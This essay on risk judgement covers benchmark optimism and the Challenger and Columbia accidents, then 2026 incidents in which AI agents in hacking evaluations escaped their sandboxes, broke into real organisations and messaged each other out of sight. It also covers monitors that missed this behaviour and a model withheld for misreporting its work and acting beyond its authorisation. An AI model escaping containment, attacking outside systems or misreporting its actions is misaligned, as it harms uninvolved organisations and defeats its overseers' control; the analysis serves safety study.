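A related paper, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), presents a framework in which an AI system never performs better in use than on the benchmark. It compares a model's knowledge to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the longer one, so the average span under her feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Similarly, when a user's tasks are spread evenly over the whole field, they often fall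 in the large gaps between the things a model knows, whereas the benchmark counts each gap once, whatever its size.

That is a plausible reason for benchmarks to be too optimistic on average, but it depends on people's tasks being spread evenly. People can learn what a system is good at and use it mostly for that. Some developers in METR's second trial said that when they had agents, they chose different types of task that suited AI. The condition in the NBER paper allows for this, and company B is an example.

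The same behaviour makes the calculation harder to use, because the mix of tasks an organisation measures before adopting a system may change afterwards. Reweighting also does not correct the error rates themselves. If maintainers would reject half of the changes that pass the tests, an average of test results will be too optimistic however a company weights it. The calculation also requires error rates by task type, which is why Gans recommends that providers publish them instead of a single score.

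Whether the mix is worth measuring depends on the error rate the organisation can accept. With a limit of 15%, the mix matters, because company B could use the system for all its work and company A could not. With a limit of 30%, neither company needs to measure it, because no mix of these four tasks can produce an error rate above 28%. Neither needs to with a limit of 1%, because even a company that did only small bug fixes would exceed it.

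## The space shuttles Challenger and Columbia: past successes read as proof of safety

The space shuttle accidents have a far more complete public record than Llama 4 and the GPT-4o update, for which much of the evidence remains inside the companies that made them. After the shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing seven astronauts, a Presidential Commission questioned the engineers and managers involved in the launch and published their memos and testimony. NASA, the US space agency, then changed its organisation. Those changes were tested in 2003, when a second shuttle, Columbia, was lost and seven more astronauts died.

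Both times, people at NASA knew about the fault beforehand. They had come to tolerate it because shuttles with the same fault kept returning safely.

### The seals

The shuttle's two booster rockets burned solid fuel inside steel cases stacked on top of one another. Each booster had three "field joints" between its cases, and each joint had two rubber O-rings to keep the hot gas in. At ignition, the gas pressure should have pushed the first ring into the gap between the metal parts and sealed it. The second ring was a backup. Putty shielded both rings from the heat, and neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, expected hot gas to touch them.

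In 1977 Thiokol tested a case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. Its engineers had calculated that the pressure would close the joint, but the joint opened, which could leave the second ring too loose to seal. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable" in a 1979 memo, but Thiokol doubted that the opening would cause serious trouble.

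Marshall's managers accepted in 1982 that the second ring was not a dependable backup. This conflicted with a NASA rule on backup systems, so headquarters waived the rule in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. According to the Presidential Commission, managers at NASA and Thiokol kept treating the second ring as a backup in all but exceptional cases.

The official who signed the waiver recalled that the booster had seemed "one of the least worrisome things" in the programme. Its design drew on the Titan III, a very reliable Air Force rocket. By 1984 more than a thousand Titan joints had flown without a failure. But the Titan's insulation kept most of the pressure off its rings, while the shuttle's rings were exposed to most of it. Even if the joints had been identical, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3/1,000 on the failure rate per joint. With six field joints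 on each shuttle, that is consistent with a failure on up to about one launch in 56.

### How the damage became normal

Hot gas first eroded an O-ring in flight in November 1981, to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody reported this to the top-level review before the next launch. When erosion recurred in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches. In laboratory tests, a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed, so managers accepted the erosion with a margin of about 5%.

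In January 1985, on the coldest launch up to then, gas got past the first O-ring in a field joint and heated the second. Thiokol called this "not desirable but ... acceptable". Three months later, an O-ring in one of the nozzle joints, which had a different design, failed to seal at all. Gas eroded it by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum.

Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, responded by imposing a launch constraint, which required someone to resolve the problem or justify flying with it. He then waived the constraint for six launches in a row. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the commission, told him that if the calculation was wrong for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joints too. Mulloy replied that a weak leak test had let a bad ring through, and that Marshall had since strengthened the test. But the stronger test also blew holes in the putty,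 giving hot gas a path to the rings.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of process the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known fault as normal because it has not yet caused a disaster. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she describes a repeating cycle:

1. Engineers find a sign of danger, such as a burnt ring.
2. They formally acknowledge that the risk has increased.
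3. They examine the evidence and find an explanation and a safety margin.
4. Managers officially accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies and returns, and the damage becomes part of normal experience.

When worse damage appears, people compare it with the damage they have already accepted. The original design allowed no damage, but by 1985 reviewers asked only whether each new case was within past experience. Vaughan argues that this could happen without anyone breaking a rule. The engineers and managers held the required reviews and signed the required forms.

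The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the commission, compared the process to Russian roulette, in which surviving one round is a poor reason to think the next is safer.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at Challenger's launch time the next morning. Thiokol's engineers feared that the boosters' rubber O-rings, stiffened by the cold, would move too slowly to seal the joints, which they had to do in less than a second. In bench tests at 100°F, a squeezed ring stayed in contact with a metal plate as the plate moved away. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

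Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, told NASA by teleconference that evening not to launch with the rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any previous flight. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected to setting a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch and said it might mean waiting until April. He had some reason to question the limit, because it came from past flights and not from a measured point of failure. He could also cite two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, although in a test device and not a real joint.

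Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they felt nobody was listening. By Boisjoly's account, a senior manager then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch.

Lund later testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Until then, Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that it was ready. The reversal mattered because the evidence was inconclusive, as Thiokol's managers said when they rejoined the call. Inconclusive evidence is enough to stop a launch when the contractor has to show that the launch is safe, but not when it has to show that the launch is unsafe. Boisjoly could not prove that the seals would fail, because damaged seals had held on every earlier flight.

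The managers were reassured by tests in which a ring with 0.125 inches cut out of it had still sealed. But these tests measured how much rubber a ring could lose, while Boisjoly was worried that a cold ring might move too slowly to seal.

Mulloy called Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, at about 11:30 that night to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters. He did not mention the argument over the seals, because he considered it settled at his level. The launch director didn't know about it either, and said afterwards that if he had known, he would not have launched below 53°F. Challenger took off with its joints at about 31°F. A joint in the right booster leaked hot gas, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight.

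### Habit or pressure?

Critics say Vaughan's account underrates pressure from managers. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position "in order to accommodate a major customer", and Boisjoly believed his managers were under a lot of pressure to launch. But Hardy thought the discussion was much like those before earlier flights, and the senior manager who had spoken to Lund said NASA's remarks made little difference to him.

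Pressure explains better than normalisation why four managers overrode their engineers within half an hour, but normalisation more easily explains why the joint was still flying in 1986. Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that a failed field joint could kill a crew, yet he told the commission that he had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions.

The two can also reinforce each other. In December 1985 a Thiokol engineer recommended closing the file on the erosion problem, although nobody had solved it. When the commission asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Closing the file would have removed the problem from the review before each flight.

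### The flights missing from the comparison

Someone on the teleconference pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, which seemed to show that cold was not the cause. According to the commission, the managers considered only flights with damaged seals. The seven flights with damage to field joints took place at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, with no clear pattern among them. After the accident, the commission charted these flights alone, then made a second chart that included the flights without damage. The second chart looks very different because almost all the flights without damage were warm.

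The commission's flight records give these totals, leaving out one flight whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights inspected | Damage to a field joint | Damage to a field or nozzle joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 66–81°F | 19 | 3 | 10 |

If temperature made no difference, the seven flights with field-joint damage would be a random selection from the 23. The chance that they would include all four of the coldest flights is

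(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (23 × 22 × 21 × 20) ≈ 0.004

or about 1 in 250. This somewhat overstates the evidence, since the dividing line between cold and warm comes from looking at the results.

The stronger leak test alone is unlikely to explain the pattern, even though all four cold flights came after Marshall had introduced it for the field joints. Of the 15 flights that had this test, six had field-joint damage, again including the four coldest. If temperature had no effect, the chance that those six would include the four coldest would be about 1 in 90.

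The pattern is much easier to miss if one counts the nozzle joints too. Damage then affects 14 of the 23 flights, and if temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among them is about 11%. An engineer who treated every burnt ring as the same problem could reasonably have concluded that temperature was unimportant. But Thiokol's engineers were worried about the field joints, and the data for those did suggest that cold contributed to the damage.

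### Estimating the risk at 31°F

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used the 23 earlier flights to ask what NASA could have predicted. One of their methods was logistic regression, which assumes that the logarithm of the odds of damage changes by the same amount with every degree:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bT

Here p is the probability of damage and T is the temperature, and a computer chooses the a and b that best fit the flight data. Estimating the probability of disaster requires further assumptions about how often a damaged joint fails completely. Dalal and colleagues estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13% for a launch at 31°F and 2% for a launch at 60°F.

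If the 13% figure is right, Challenger was likely to survive the launch. If it had, NASA would have had a successful flight at 31°F, and anyone who raised the same concern before another cold launch would have found it harder to make the case.

The exact percentage is not very reliable, because 31°F was 22 degrees colder than the coldest previous launch. Suppose that a joint has a 20% chance of damage at 53°F, and that the odds double with every 6 degrees of cooling. The chance at 31°F is then about 76%, but if the effect of cold levels off below 53°F, it stays at 20%. Both curves could fit the earlier flights equally well. *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) describes logistic regression as inherently unsuited to such a forecast. In the paper's own model, experts state how strong they think the effect of temperature is. This makes the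 assumption explicit, but it cannot replace data from launches at such low temperatures.

NASA could see a reason to wait even without an exact figure. The seals had performed worse in the cold, bench tests suggested why, and no shuttle had launched at anywhere near 31°F.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In his appendix to the Presidential Commission's report, Feynman wrote that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing the shuttle and its crew on a flight at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman also quoted a NASA document that gave the probability of success on a crewed flight as "necessarily very close to 1.0", and he could not tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

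The shuttle's 24 successful flights before Challenger were weak evidence for choosing between the engineers' risk estimate of 1 in 100 and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. An unbroken run of 24 successes had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right and was almost certain if the managers were. The record therefore made the managers' figure only about 1.3 times more credible relative to the engineers'. It was also compatible with a risk as high as 12% per flight.

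Some people at NASA distrusted such calculations altogether. "Statistics don't count for anything," its former head of reliability said in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989). It is arguably reasonable to rely on engineering judgement when a rocket has flown only a few times, but the engineers were also far more pessimistic than the managers. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

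### Columbia

After Challenger, NASA created a safety office at headquarters and redesigned the booster joint, adding a third O-ring and heaters. No booster joint destroyed another shuttle. Boisjoly was unimpressed, and argued in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk* that the two organizations had not rethought risk enough.

The shuttle then flew 87 times without losing a crew. If the true risk was still 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of a run that long was 42%.

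On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February, as the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere, hot gas entered the damaged wing and destroyed the shuttle. NASA's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed such debris, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures. Managers had come to see the damage as something for technicians to repair between flights. When foam from the same part of the tank struck a booster in October 2002, managers kept flying without classifying the strike as an anomaly.

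While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing. The board counted three requests, and managers pursued none of them. The engineers had to show that the pictures were mandatory, but they needed the pictures to find out how serious the damage was. The board saw the same reversal of the burden of proof as in 1986.

The engineers estimated the damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles with a formula fitted to debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. It predicted that the foam could go through a tile, but they discounted this because the formula usually overestimated damage. After the accident, investigators fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches across.

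The board concluded that NASA had not removed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. The headquarters safety office had no direct authority over the shuttle programme, and the programme's safety staff depended on the programme for money. Vaughan helped write the board's comparison of the two accidents, so the board's agreement with her theory is not independent confirmation. The requests for pictures and the long history of foam strikes are still good evidence for her theory, because the board documented them from NASA's records.

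### The independent technical authority

The board recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would control the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. They would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund them directly, and they would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The proposal would have separated two jobs that Mulloy held before Challenger, getting the boosters ready and deciding whether to waive the constraint on them.

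NASA first set up such an authority under its chief engineer. In 2006 it moved the authority to senior engineers at each NASA centre. They reported through the centre instead of through the programme they were checking, but they were closer to the programme's daily work than the separate body the board had described.

In 2005 an outside task group found that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations that the board wanted completed before the next flight, but had not fully met the one on stopping the tank from shedding debris. Seven members of the group also criticised the agency's leadership and engineering rigour. When Discovery flew that July, new cameras showed a large piece of foam coming off the tank. The foam missed the shuttle, but NASA did not treat the safe return as proof that the tank was acceptable. It stopped launches for almost a year and removed the part that had shed the foam.

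Before the next launch, in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against flying because foam could still break off other parts of the tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The two objectors accepted that the crew had this protection and did not appeal. This time the objection reached the person making the decision, and he answered it openly. The shuttle returned safely, but one safe flight is only weak evidence about who judged the risk correctly.

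## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

In 2026, several AI developers tested how well AI agents could hack, in environments that they believed had no open route to the internet. Some of the agents reached the internet anyway and broke into the computers of real organisations. Unlike the space shuttle managers, who knew about the faults in the seals and the foam and came to accept them, the developers mostly did not know about the faults in their test environments.

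Developers have to judge whether a test environment is ready as well as whether a product is, which means deciding whether a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems, will contain the agent being tested. Mistakes are especially dangerous in hacking tests, because developers switch off the safeguards that normally stop a model from attacking computers. This lets them measure what the model could do without the safeguards, but it is safe only if the isolation works.

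| Tests | When agents broke in | How the developer found out | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | 11–13 July (Hugging Face) | Security alert on 19 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's, with the contractor Irregular | January, and from April | Searches of its records in July and August | 30 July (all but the January case) |
| Meta's, with Irregular | – | – | 5 August |
| Google's, with Irregular | May | – (it knew in July) | 18 September |

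### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents in OpenAI's hacking evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security alert about OpenAI's own systems led to an investigation. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

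OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In late May a team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board, and also noticed cases of internet access that the rules did not allow. According to OpenAI's accompanying technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and its message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' heavy activity crashed an internal software service, and OpenAI found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

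The restart on 7 July relied on a judgement of readiness made with incomplete information. The leaders handling the response did not know that the message board existed or why communication between agents mattered, although the staff who handled the June alert already knew about the board. If the leaders thought they were dealing with an ordinary security hole, it was normal to repair it and carry on. But agents that had already found one way out, and could share what they learned, were likely to find another.

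Agents had unintended internet access by 26 May, but OpenAI did not understand what they had done with it until 20 July, 55 days later. OpenAI had software that monitored models' written reasoning for dangerous behaviour, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This may be a little optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

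Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI on behalf of METR, with help from the research organisation Redwood Research. They say that, except where their report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the six days between the end of the attack and the alert. The evidence on how OpenAI handled the warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, though it has little reason to invent its own failures.

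OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release and moved staff to security and safety work. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Nolan (2026). OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. The company now requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also now requires responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff had let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would need a reason to let it continue. The burden of proof was the reverse on the night before the Challenger launch, when Thiokol's engineers were expected to show that launching was unsafe.

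In addition to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government in September. Since then, according to a news report that Willison quotes, OpenAI has added monitoring that lets staff stop training immediately if models misuse the internet. Willison also records that outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had exchanged thousands of messages on public wikis and had attacked RubyGems, a software registry, in May. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found activity by OpenAI's agents there too.

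### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day, and had found three incidents by 24 July. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), says that it reviewed 141,006 runs and that in six of them, beginning in April, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

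Anthropic stresses that it found the incidents through a proactive review. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a published letter that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught them. Both points are fair. Anthropic looked voluntarily, but it started only after a rival's failure, and within two days it found evidence that it had held for up to three months.

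The first review, in July, missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Its mistaken belief had therefore stood for about six months. The July review had covered runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet, but the automated search that selected them overlooked others with the same open connection. The company blames its wish to disclose quickly. Another cause seems to be that the review partly relied on Anthropic's knowledge of which environments were open, which had been wrong in the first place. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

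Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models, because the prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and Claude's written reasoning often described real systems as simulated. It later concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. In the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, researchers reran the model from points in the transcript with stronger hints that the setting was real. Its behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

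An agent may not stop if its test environment's isolation fails, so a developer can't count on that when judging whether the environment is ready. One of Anthropic's models stopped after realising that its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, sets out the changes. The company had paused external hacking evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It had also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still on hold. It built software that blocks an agent's attempt to escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who run unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now:

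- verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and have the model try to escape under close supervision;
- confirm that the task has a solution;
- state which systems and actions are off limits;
- monitor the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic as the test runs.

An agent that cannot finish a task by permitted means may look for other ways to do it, so it matters whether evaluation tasks are solvable. In the OpenAI evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

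Anthropic also asks testers to write "you should not access the internet" instead of "you do not have internet access". The old wording presented the company's assumption to the agent as fact. If the connection was open, the prompt was false and gave the agent a reason to treat real computers as part of the exercise. The new wording still applies if the isolation fails.

### Irregular and the division of responsibility

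All four Anthropic incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities for several leading developers. Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company during an Irregular test, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the internet in Irregular's tests, and Willison notes that one model attacked a real website.

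Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also in an Irregular test. Google knew about it in July but confirmed it only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. The company said that its model had done no harm and had ended each intrusion when it found that the target was real. Those are reasons to consider the incidents less serious, but even a harmless breach is evidence that a model can reach real systems from a test environment. Google withheld evidence that could have led other developers to check their own test environments.

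In Anthropic's tests, Irregular built the exercises and the environment, while Anthropic supplied the model and a prompt that ruled out internet access. Anthropic says the internet connection was open because of a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, and that neither knew it was open. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that some tests need internet access to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet, so the company had some reason to treat access as a setting that varied from test to test. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, which suggests that the earlier arrangements were unclear.

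Neither company says that it left the check to the other, but it is natural to infer this. A developer that hires a specialist will tend to assume that the specialist has tested its own equipment. The specialist, typically working to a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, may assume that the customer has approved the setup. Anthropic has since said that it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which is sensible because the developer decides whether to hand over a model without its safeguards.

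In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticizes Irregular's account for giving no dates, naming nobody responsible for the fixes, and offering no way to verify them. Irregular also did not say how many incidents there had been. It argued that the cases its customers disclosed were not materially separate because they came from one evaluation scenario. Woodward answered that several incidents can share a cause.

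### How the belief lasted

Anthropic says it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had assumed the configuration was right. It acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before testing would have helped reveal the mistake. A simple check, such as trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment, might have been enough.

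This explanation does not fit OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox and its agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. Trying to open a web page from inside the sandbox would probably have failed, which would have wrongly reassured the company. OpenAI doesn't describe its validation in detail, but it presumably covered the weaknesses people could think of, while the agents were being tested on whether they could find others.

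Both companies also had records they could have used to correct their mistakes. Anthropic admits that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. Six of the 141,006 runs involved breaches, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 4% chance of including at least one. To have a 50% chance, Anthropic would have had to review more than 15,000 transcripts.

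Irregular says that logs of hacking tests are hard to monitor because they are full of attacks that the agents are supposed to make. Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec told The Record that this seemed like a problem to solve before selling such tests. It is hard to tell from these logs whether an action is hostile, but easier to look for connections to addresses outside the exercise. Anthropic's larger search began by looking for public internet addresses and similar signs, which reduced 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million for closer review.

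Unread logs are a weaker explanation for what happened at OpenAI, where staff looked at the evidence on 27 June, identified the evaluation and the message board, and still let the run continue. The leaders who dealt with the July outage either did not learn what these staff knew, or did not learn it in a form that showed why it mattered.

Earlier uneventful runs may also have reassured people, though this too is an inference, since no company says it counted them as evidence. Anthropic had been running hacking evaluations since February 2025, and a long period without visible trouble gives people little reason to recheck a setting. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

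At that rate, runs without a breach are very weak evidence of isolation. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10% chance that the connection is open, and that an open connection leads to a breach in one run out of 10,000. After 5,000 runs without a breach, that estimate falls only to about 6%. An agent that never tries to reach the internet does not test the isolation at all, unlike a shuttle flight, which always put pressure on the seals. Combining runs from several developers would not add much if they all came from the same faulty environment.

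The breach rate also depends heavily on the exercise, so a low rate in one set of exercises can be a poor guide to another. The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in tests from 25 to 28 July, but misjudged how they would behave. According to the institute's report, which Willison quotes, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts at two challenges.

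### Whether the tests did their job

One defence of the companies is that tests exist to reveal faults, and Irregular argues that finding these problems shows the need for rigorous testing. This is partly right, because developers cannot learn how a model behaves without its safeguards if they leave them on. OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the evaluation can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's ordinary setup and instructions. A test under those conditions would have been safer, but it would have revealed less about what the model could do if somebody removed the protections. Anthropic's earlier pre-release tests had given no warning of behaviour this serious, and the company has since added tests modelled on its incidents.

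However, the tests were measuring the agents, not the isolation that was supposed to protect everyone else from whatever the agents did. Testing can justify damage inside the test environment, but it did not justify harming the organisations that the agents attacked. They had not agreed to take part, and some did not know they had been involved.

The tests also did not reveal most of these faults when they happened. Anthropic learned of its breaches by rereading old transcripts, and outside researchers exposed some of OpenAI's. Testing finds a fault only if somebody examines the results. A developer that expects its agents to behave in surprising ways has more reason than usual to monitor them.

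### Whether greater capability called for a new check

OpenAI fairly clearly could have tested its sandbox more thoroughly before running its own evaluation. The evaluation measured whether a model could find and exploit security flaws, which is also the skill an agent needs to escape from a sandbox. The fact that a sandbox held one model is therefore weaker evidence that it will hold a more capable one. OpenAI says that its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. That may explain why it did not foresee the particular flaws, but even without foreseeing them, it could have first had the agents attack the sandbox under supervision.

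In early April, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, and began a company-wide effort to strengthen them. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. By Anthropic's account, the effort did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Greater model capability did prompt a new check on evaluations, but that check did not cover the environments where models ran without their usual safeguards.

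Capability mattered less in the failures at Irregular. The web connection was already open, and Anthropic says its models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. Checking the connection would have been worthwhile for any agent that could use it, however skilled. More capable agents mainly increased the harm an unnoticed mistake could do.

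Better checks may also become less reliable as agents improve. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers said that stronger security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the old transcripts, the monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But some monitors that review an agent's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most such incidents today, but accepts that this may not hold for stronger models.

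## Models held back in 2026: GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's pause

After these incidents, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and Anthropic announced in November that it had postponed training its next model. Meta had held back Behemoth the year before because the model disappointed the company's engineers, but OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even though it was better than its predecessor at finishing long tasks.

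### What OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan, and OpenAI confirmed it later that day, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

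The new model was less prone to stopping before a task was finished, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". But Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it had become less reliable at explaining what it had done and more prone to carrying on without asking permission, even using outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. OpenAI calls the second problem one of "scope authorization".

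The improvement and the faults may be closely related. Suppose 20 of an agent's 100 tasks require a password that nobody has given it. An agent that stops and asks will finish 80, but one that searches other people's files for the password might finish all 100 and rank higher on a benchmark that counts finished tasks. If it also leaves the search out of its report, the user will probably be pleased too. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o had a similar weakness, because it counted flattery as an improvement.

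This time OpenAI had tests for the faults themselves. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, the concerns came from OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explaining that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain also said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, and that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off.

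Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will use Astra's underlying model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause of the problems, and apply reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault does not necessarily remove the fault. He wanted evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests.

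### What outsiders could not check

Jain described the kind of failure but not how often it happened. "Higher levels" of deception could mean a rise from 1% of tasks to 2%, or from 10% to 30%. Jain also didn't make clear whether OpenAI had set the bar before testing, as a launch-blocking criterion, or had judged the results too poor after seeing them. "Didn't quite meet" suggests the model came close to the standard, but the standard itself is unknown.

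Barez's comments appear in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (29 September). He pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly defined scope and authorisation, and he called for independent oversight of such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model and compared releasing it to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he said the information released so far did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

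It is also unclear how the decision affected the model's use inside OpenAI. Jain said the company wanted development to be safe whether a model was inside the company or with users, but also said the bar for release was especially high. Cancelling a public release does not by itself stop OpenAI's staff from using the model, and a model that misreports its work could mislead them.

### Why OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

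Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models that it rated Critical for hacking ability (*Path to Astra*, OpenAI, 2026). The company began the rollout on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. According to Axios, it reserved the full hacking capabilities for a small group of testers. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests.

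These two decisions can be consistent. The main danger OpenAI identified in GPT-6 Astra was that somebody would use its skills for an attack, and a developer can reduce that danger by restricting who has access to them. Restricting access helps much less with the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, which could affect an honest customer with a harmless request. An agent that refuses hacking requests could still overstep its instructions while tidying somebody's files.

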